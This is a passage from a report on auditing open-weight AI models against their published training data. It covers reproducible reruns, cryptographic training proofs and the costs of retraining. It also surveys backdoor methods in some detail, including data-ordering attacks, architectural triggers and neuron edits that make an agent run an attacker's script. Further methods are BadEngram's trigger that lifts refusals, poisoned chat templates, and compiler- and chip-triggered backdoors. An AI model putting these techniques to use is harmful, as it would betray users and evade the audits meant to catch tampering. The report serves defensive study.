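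A patient attacker could spread the 250 gibberish documents over 250 of Open-1B's usual batches, making each batch only about 0.04 percent poison. The shortcut also compares only the layers that the checker updates, so a developer could calculate those honestly and tamper with the earlier layers. Checking more layers would reduce that risk but take longer.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) took another approach, controlling hardware differences so that an outside auditor could repeat the training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that this still requires an auditor with the resources to do so.

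### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would let people check the weights without rerunning the training. The developer produces a short file showing that a calculation was carried out correctly, and anyone can verify it quickly. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing private inputs, such as the training data. Secrecy hardly matters when the data is published, but quick verification would still help people who can't afford to retrain a model.

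These proofs are far too slow for training large models from scratch. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system that proves each training step, takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take about 2.3 years, and a training step for a large language model involves much more arithmetic. Another system took about 100 hours to prove that training on CIFAR-10 had followed certain privacy rules.

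Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because it leaves most of the weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice the size. Proving 10,000 steps with the smaller adapter would take about two days. A laptop could then verify the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. The proof could show that a published adapter came from the declared examples, but not where the underlying model came from.

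Some faster methods prove something else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that training followed every step from proofs that a model produced a given answer or that its training had a particular property. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it proves how well the finished model performs on test text that an auditor chooses, and doesn't check how the model was trained. Its main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. A model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test text.

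Proofs could be most valuable for data that a developer can't publish. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. A hospital, for example, could answer questions about its patient records without releasing them. This would partly close the gap in the Open Source AI Definition, although auditors would still have to know which calculations to request.

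### Random numbers that the developer cannot choose

Repeating a run with the developer's own random numbers would also repeat any backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this:

- **The checker supplies the random numbers.** The developer must use them as part of the input. This is simple, but everyone else has to trust the checker.
- **The developer proves that the numbers are random.** The proof has to cover how the developer drew them as well as how the training used them.
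- **Several independent servers generate them together.** Each server first commits to a secret number, then all of them reveal their numbers and combine them. If at least one server is honest, the others can't choose the result, though the protocol needs a rule for servers that refuse to reveal their numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues meant these methods to be used with a proof that training ran correctly, and producing that proof takes the developer much more work than training alone. They also see a more basic limitation, which is that the approach works when a client specifies the training method and pays someone else to run it, but is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the developer's expertise to choose that method.

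Choi and colleagues' seed offers a less demanding safeguard. Because the seed is a 32-bit number, a developer can try only about 4.3 billion seeds without changing the data, far too few to find the backdoor hidden in random features by luck. Even if each random list had a one-in-ten chance of fitting the secret key, the probability that 1,000 lists would all fit would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But a developer could still search for a seed that gives some milder advantage. Open-1B uses the seed 42 for everything, which gives little reason to suspect a search because 42 is a familiar choice among programmers.

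### OLMo and Apertus

The OLMo and Apertus model families are natural test cases because their developers publish much more than weights. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a group of five small language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The full training state is also available, according to Ai2's *Olmicro* download page. A checker needs it to continue a run properly, because it includes the running averages and other records that training software keeps in addition to the weights.

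Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center, CSCS. The October 2026 version has models with 8 and 70 billion weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists the training and evaluation code, downloadable versions of all the datasets, and checkpoints from successive stages of later training, so an outsider could start from the published base model and repeat just one of these stages. The reinforcement learning stage would be harder to check with Choi and colleagues' protocol, which requires the data to exist before training begins.

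The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website describes all of this as "documented and reproducible", but Donaghy and colleagues say that neither Apertus nor OLMo can be fully verified, because someone who followed the recipe exactly would still get slightly different weights. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the website means that others can follow the process, while Donaghy and colleagues want an identical result. A checker could still rerun segments of the training and allow for small differences, provided that the release specifies the order of the data. The release of *SwaFlow* (2026), another fully open group of language models, includes that order and 386 training states from which an outsider can resume training.

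For some of these models, the developers' figures are enough to estimate the cost of a full rerun. The prices below assume that renting a GPU costs $5 an hour for Nvidia's B300 and $3 for the older H100:

| Model | Reported training | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, first stage only | 8 B300s for about a day | 190 | $1,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 128 B300s for about a week | 21,500 | $108,000 |
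| Open-1B | 48 H100s for 27.8 days | 32,000 | $96,000 |

Training cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. Training a model the size of the larger Apertus on the text used for Olmicro 2.7B would therefore cost about 26 times as much, or $2.8 million. These figures exclude staff, storage and failed attempts, and hold only if the outsider can run the training as efficiently as the people who designed it.

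There is little evidence that outsiders have checked published weights against the published data. Olmicro 2.7B had been public for only five days by December 5, less time than its training took. Donaghy and colleagues write that someone with enough resources could build a model similar to OLMo or Apertus from the published recipe, but they don't cite anyone who has. Choi and colleagues carried out part of a check on someone else's models, using the published data order and checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. They found the expected memorization pattern, most clearly in the largest model. This is evidence that the models were trained on the listed data in the listed order, but not that they were trained on nothing else.

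### One checker for everyone

One university or government institute could repeat a model's training and publish the result for everyone who can't afford to do so. Many institutions could afford this for the smaller open models. Choi and colleagues warn that repeating every training run would require a government to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. But a checker could limit itself to the far smaller number of widely used models with complete releases.

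Users would then have to trust the checker, and how much trust they need depends on whether the training is exactly repeatable. If it is, a checker who finds a mismatch can point to the step where it occurs, and anyone with a suitable computer can confirm it. A report that every step matched is harder to verify, because someone would have to repeat all the work. Several institutions could divide the steps and recheck some of one another's results.

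If the training isn't exactly repeatable, the developer can blame a reported mismatch on the checker's hardware, and the checker may be unable to prove that a small difference was deliberate. In that case, the institution might do better to publish its own retrained weights for users, as Allbery suggested for Debian. Users would then have to trust the institution, rather than the developer, to have trained the weights on the published data.

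## Backdoors added outside the training data

An institution that retrains a model from clean published data can still end up with a backdoored one. Researchers have planted backdoors through the order of the training examples, the design of the network, the compiler that prepares a finished model to run, tampered random numbers, and provably hidden changes to the weights. Searching the training data finds none of these. A correspondence check may find them, depending on where the attacker intervened.

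### The order of the training data

Training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, so earlier batches affect what the model learns from later ones. Take two batches, A and B, and let g_A and g_B be the directions in which the error on each grows fastest at the starting weights. With step size η, training on A and then B changes the weights by approximately

−η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A,

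where H_B describes how g_B changes as the weights move. In the opposite order, the last term becomes η²H_A g_B. The difference is small for one pair of batches but can add up over thousands of steps.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, planted a backdoor by choosing which training examples went into each batch, without altering any of them. They calculated how a batch of poisoned images would have changed the weights, then looked for genuine, correctly labeled images that would together cause nearly the same change. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91 percent of the time when the attacker could see the model during training and 68 percent when the attacker had to rely on a stand-in model, compared with 99 percent for ordinary poisoned images. The results varied considerably between runs. The attacker doesn't need to know the dataset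 in advance, because the malicious code can collect the examples as they pass through during the first round of training. That code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage software or the program that draws random samples.

It is less clear how much an attacker can do by changing only the order of the training data. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered whole batches without changing their contents, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 11 to 12 percentage points, but the accuracy of a small news classifier hardly changed. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) likewise found that a harmful sequence at the start of training reduced accuracy only modestly.

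*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a far larger effect on a small arithmetic task. Networks trained on the examples in either of two fixed orders reached 99.5 percent accuracy on new problems, while a network trained on the same examples with ordinary shuffling stayed at 0.3 percent. But those networks were trained on the same short sequence hundreds of times, and a large language model is trained on most of its text far fewer times. Neither 2026 experiment tried to plant a backdoor, and none of the three involved a large language model.

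LeDoux argues that no audit of content can detect manipulation of the training order, which is true if the audit covers only the examples. A correspondence check can expose the manipulation if the published order differs from the malicious one used in training. For example, if a hacked storage system fed a company's model a different sequence from the one its training code specified, an outsider who reran the code would get different weights from the company's. But if the company itself chose the malicious order and published it, the rerun would reproduce the backdoor and the check would pass.

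An auditor therefore needs to know how the order of the training data was chosen as well as what it was. Choi and colleagues' protocol helps because it derives the order from a hash of the data. Its memorization test, which takes little compute, could also detect documents that had moved from one segment of training to another, though not documents rearranged within a segment.

### The network's architecture

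A network's architecture specifies the steps of its calculation and how they connect, and training then sets the weights. Companies often download an architecture that someone else has written and train it on their own data.

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who wants to avoid a license plate camera on a private road. The driver publishes an architecture that misreads any plate with a particular sticker beside it, and the road's owner downloads it.

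An earlier backdoor of this kind reacted only to a checkerboard pattern and made the network's answers almost random. Langford and colleagues showed how to build one that detects any pattern and produces a chosen answer. They made simple logic gates from operations that networks commonly use, such as addition and taking the sign of a number, and combined the gates into a trigger detector. The detector contains no weights, so training can't change it. The network's owner could discard every weight, retrain from scratch on clean images and still have the backdoor.

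Retraining works against tampered random numbers but not against this kind of backdoor. If Debian retrained such a network, it would ship the backdoor in its own weights. A correspondence check would also pass, because the published data and code do produce the published model.

A content check can find the backdoor if it covers the code. Unlike the training data, an architecture definition is short enough for one person to read, but a reader may still miss the backdoor. In a study by Langford and colleagues, machine learning developers identified the suspicious components only 37 percent of the time. When asked to choose between two models, they picked the backdoored one a third of the time, mostly because of coding style. Language models were better than the developers at spotting the backdoors. An auditor could also compare the code with the original design, but popular versions often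 differ from the original for innocent reasons, so the auditor would have to explain each difference.

### Edits to finished weights

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote backdoors directly into the weights of already trained image classifiers. They found neurons that contributed little to the network's output on normal images and altered them to respond strongly to a trigger and push the output toward a chosen class. The method needed no training data, only a few similar images. Across four datasets and four kinds of network, the trigger worked at least 96 percent of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by no more than about 3 percent.

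The altered neurons could also stay almost inactive on ordinary images. Fine-tuning barely changes a neuron that contributes nothing to the output, so a defender who used it with clean data could leave the backdoor in place. Hong and colleagues did not expect a complete defense, because an attacker who knows how a detector works can adjust the edits to avoid it. They suggested that outsourced models come with a cryptographic proof of honest training.

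Zeng and colleagues applied this method to language models that act as agents, creating backdoors by rewriting fewer than ten neurons. Each rewritten neuron forces one token of the output, and a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script takes only a few tokens. In a model with 8 billion weights, they rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 recorded sessions to fit the edits. The model then issued the command in 98.8 percent of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary ones. On a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, the same approach worked 51 percent of the time with 23 sessions and 84 percent with about 2,400. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026.

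Some recent models have an extra component that an auditor could overlook. It looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table of learned numbers, and a small group of other weights controls how much of the result is added to the main calculation. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, about 51 billion of the 176 billion weights are in such a table.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, planted a backdoor in this component. They left the table and the main network alone and changed only the weights that process what the table returns, or 0.019 percent of the model. The trigger was a meaningless string, and its purpose was to make the model comply with harmful requests:

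| Set of harmful requests | Original model with trigger | Altered model without trigger | Altered model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115 requests) | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | 0% | 0% | 64.0% |

The altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, so a routine test would probably not reveal the change. Fogel and colleagues added text designed to get around refusals to every harmful request, and this contributed to the trigger's effect. However, the same text had little effect on the original model.

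They also supply a program that checks the hash of every model file against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. This detects tampering with a model on its way to the user, but it would accept a model that already had a backdoor when the publisher signed the list.

A correspondence check can also catch a dishonest publisher, because none of these edits comes from the training data and repeating the training would give different weights. The check has to cover every component, and an approximate check could still miss a small edit. For example, if each edited weight in the Qwen model had moved about as far as an average weight does during one segment of training, the edit would amount to only about 1.4 percent of the distance that the whole model moved.

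When the suspect model is a modified copy of a trusted one, an auditor can compare the two sets of weights without any training data. Zeng and colleagues recommend this because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas their backdoor edits change a few weights a lot.

An attacker can even leave the weights alone and alter a file that comes with them, such as the chat template. This small file arranges a conversation in the format the model expects, and it can add instructions that the user doesn't see. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes tests of backdoored templates on eighteen open models from seven families. Neither the training data nor a comparison of weights would reveal such a backdoor, but an auditor can read the template.

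### Compression and compilers

Many people run a compressed copy of a model because it needs less memory. The usual compression method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, would turn 0.4 into 0 and 0.6 into 1. An attacker can look for weights that make the model behave well at full precision but give it a backdoor once they are rounded.

According to *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), researchers first described such backdoors in 2021 and later extended them to commercial software. The paper also cites a 2026 method in which the user's own fine-tuning activates the malicious behavior.

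Testing the full-precision model can't reveal how it behaves after rounding, so an auditor has to test the compressed version, and still needs the trigger to find the backdoor. The published data contain no trace of the attack. A correspondence check on the full-precision weights would expose the attack, because honest training wouldn't produce weights that someone had adjusted for their effect after rounding. Repeating only the compression would detect a doctored compressed copy of a sound model uploaded by a stranger, but not malicious original weights, because an honest compression program would produce the same backdoor from them.

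Backdoors added at the next stage, compilation, are the closest to Thompson's attack. A machine learning compiler translates a model into instructions that run quickly on a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered such a compiler to add a trigger detector to the models it compiled. The altered compiler recognizes whether a model handles text or images, much as Thompson's compiler recognized the source code of `login`, and chooses a suitable trigger.

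One of their text triggers was the spacing between repeated uses of the word "and". A passage with the right spacing made a harmful-content filter classify it as harmless. The pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, and the chance of guessing it is about one in four million. The image trigger is vastly harder to guess. Both backdoors worked every time and had no effect on normal inputs.

The data, training code and weights are all clean in this attack, so both checks pass. Clifford and colleagues note that an earlier scheme for proving that a developer did the training would not detect it either. They conclude that security requires assurance about the whole chain, including the data, the architecture, the compiler and the hardware specification. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a short Light Blue Touchpaper post about the work, adds the order of the data to this list.

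ImpNet lacks the self-reproducing part of Thompson's attack, so anyone with the altered compiler's source code could find the extra rule there. But a machine learning compiler is built by an ordinary compiler, and a doctored ordinary compiler could insert the rule without leaving it in the source. The older remedies apply because people wrote this software as ordinary source code. An auditor can review the machine learning compiler's source, build it reproducibly and use diverse double-compiling to check the ordinary compiler.

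Those remedies don't help if the compiler has not been tampered with and the weights are designed to exploit it. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) made models that were harmless until an official, unmodified compiler processed them. Compilers save time by combining steps. For example, they may replace "multiply by 0.1, add 0.3, subtract 0.1" with "multiply by 0.1, add 0.2". The two versions are mathematically equal, but rounding can make the results differ very slightly. In tests on three models, the differences were below one part in a million and never changed an answer.

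Chen and colleagues altered the weights so that a trigger magnified this difference as it passed through the network. They tested six models with three compilers. Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found no sign of it. After compilation, it worked every time, and the answers to normal inputs stayed the same. An auditor would need to test the compiled model and would still have to find the trigger. A correspondence check would not require finding the trigger, because the altered weights would not match the result of honest training.

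The same team examined the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found patterns in 31 of them that could change a model's answer after compilation. Nobody is known to have planted these patterns, so they do not show that the models contain deliberate backdoors.

### The same weights on different hardware

Different chips also round numbers differently, and an attacker can use this to make the chip part of the trigger. In CertiK's demonstration, the team typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The calculator opened when the model ran on a Mac, but Codex gave a polite reply when the same weights ran on an Nvidia A100. The weight files had matching hashes, and nothing in the model's code checked which device it was on.

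CertiK had started with the treatment of numbers extremely close to zero, one of the differences that the software behind Open-1B removes. When the team ran a test doubling 4,096 such numbers on both machines, the Mac returned zero every time, while the A100 was always correct.

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, needed a much smaller contrast, using only Nvidia chips. They altered image classifiers to give different answers on different chips for one chosen image. They first brought the network close to a tie between two classes for that image, then adjusted the weights until rounding differences made one chip choose the first class and another chip choose the second. This succeeded in more than 94 percent of attempts for every pair of devices whose arithmetic differed at all, but was much less reliable with five chosen images.

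Loose and colleagues extended the idea to language models and removed the need for a chosen input. One set of changes to the weights magnifies the difference between chips into a clear internal signal, and another makes the model's answers depend on that signal. Their altered Qwen model wrote vulnerable code in 49 percent of test tasks on the target chip, an A100, but in only 15.7 percent on the auditor's chip, an H200. The tasks were hard, and the rate was already 11.8 percent before they added the malicious behavior, so an auditor could mistake the H200 results for ordinary coding errors.

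These backdoors can be fragile. In a simpler version that identified the chip with an invisible character, removing the smallest 10 percent of the weights almost eliminated the effect, as did switching to more precise arithmetic. Higher precision may not stop an attacker who plans for it, since Möller and colleagues built effective backdoors at that same precision. They found that training the altered classifiers further on clean data worked better, with at most 6 percent of the backdoors still working after a single step.

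Searching the training data would not find a hardware backdoor. An auditor who tests the model's behavior needs the same kind of chip and the same software as the users. A correspondence check doesn't require that chip, because it can establish that someone altered the weights without having to trigger the misbehavior.

### What a developer would have to release

The table shows how each item a developer could release would help an auditor. "Inspect" means the implant may be visible in the item. "Rerun" means the item helps the auditor repeat the training and compare the weights. "Test" means the auditor can use the item to run the model under the conditions in which the backdoor works, although most of these backdoors also need a particular input.

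| Where the backdoor enters | Data | Code | Data order and seed | Checkpoints | Software and hardware used to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the data | Rerun | Inspect, rerun | Inspect, rerun | Rerun | No help |
| Architecture | No help | Inspect | No help | No help | No help |
| Finished weights, including BadEngram | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | No help |
| Chat template | No help | No help | No help | No help | Inspect the template |
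| Weights altered to misbehave after compression | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | Test |
| Doctored compiler (ImpNet) | No help | No help | No help | No help | Inspect |
| Weights altered to exploit an honest compiler | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | Test |
| Weights altered to exploit a particular chip | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | Test |

Against the attacks in the table, the training data are useful only for repeating the training run. They help with five of the eight attacks, but only if the auditor also has the code, the data order, the random seed and enough computing power. Checkpoints are not essential, but they let the auditor rerun one segment at a time.

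The last column is partly outside the developer's control. A developer can publish its chat template and list the compilers, compression settings and chips it used to test the model, but people who download the weights may run them on a different setup. They would then have to repeat the tests on their own equipment or use slower software that gives identical results on every chip.
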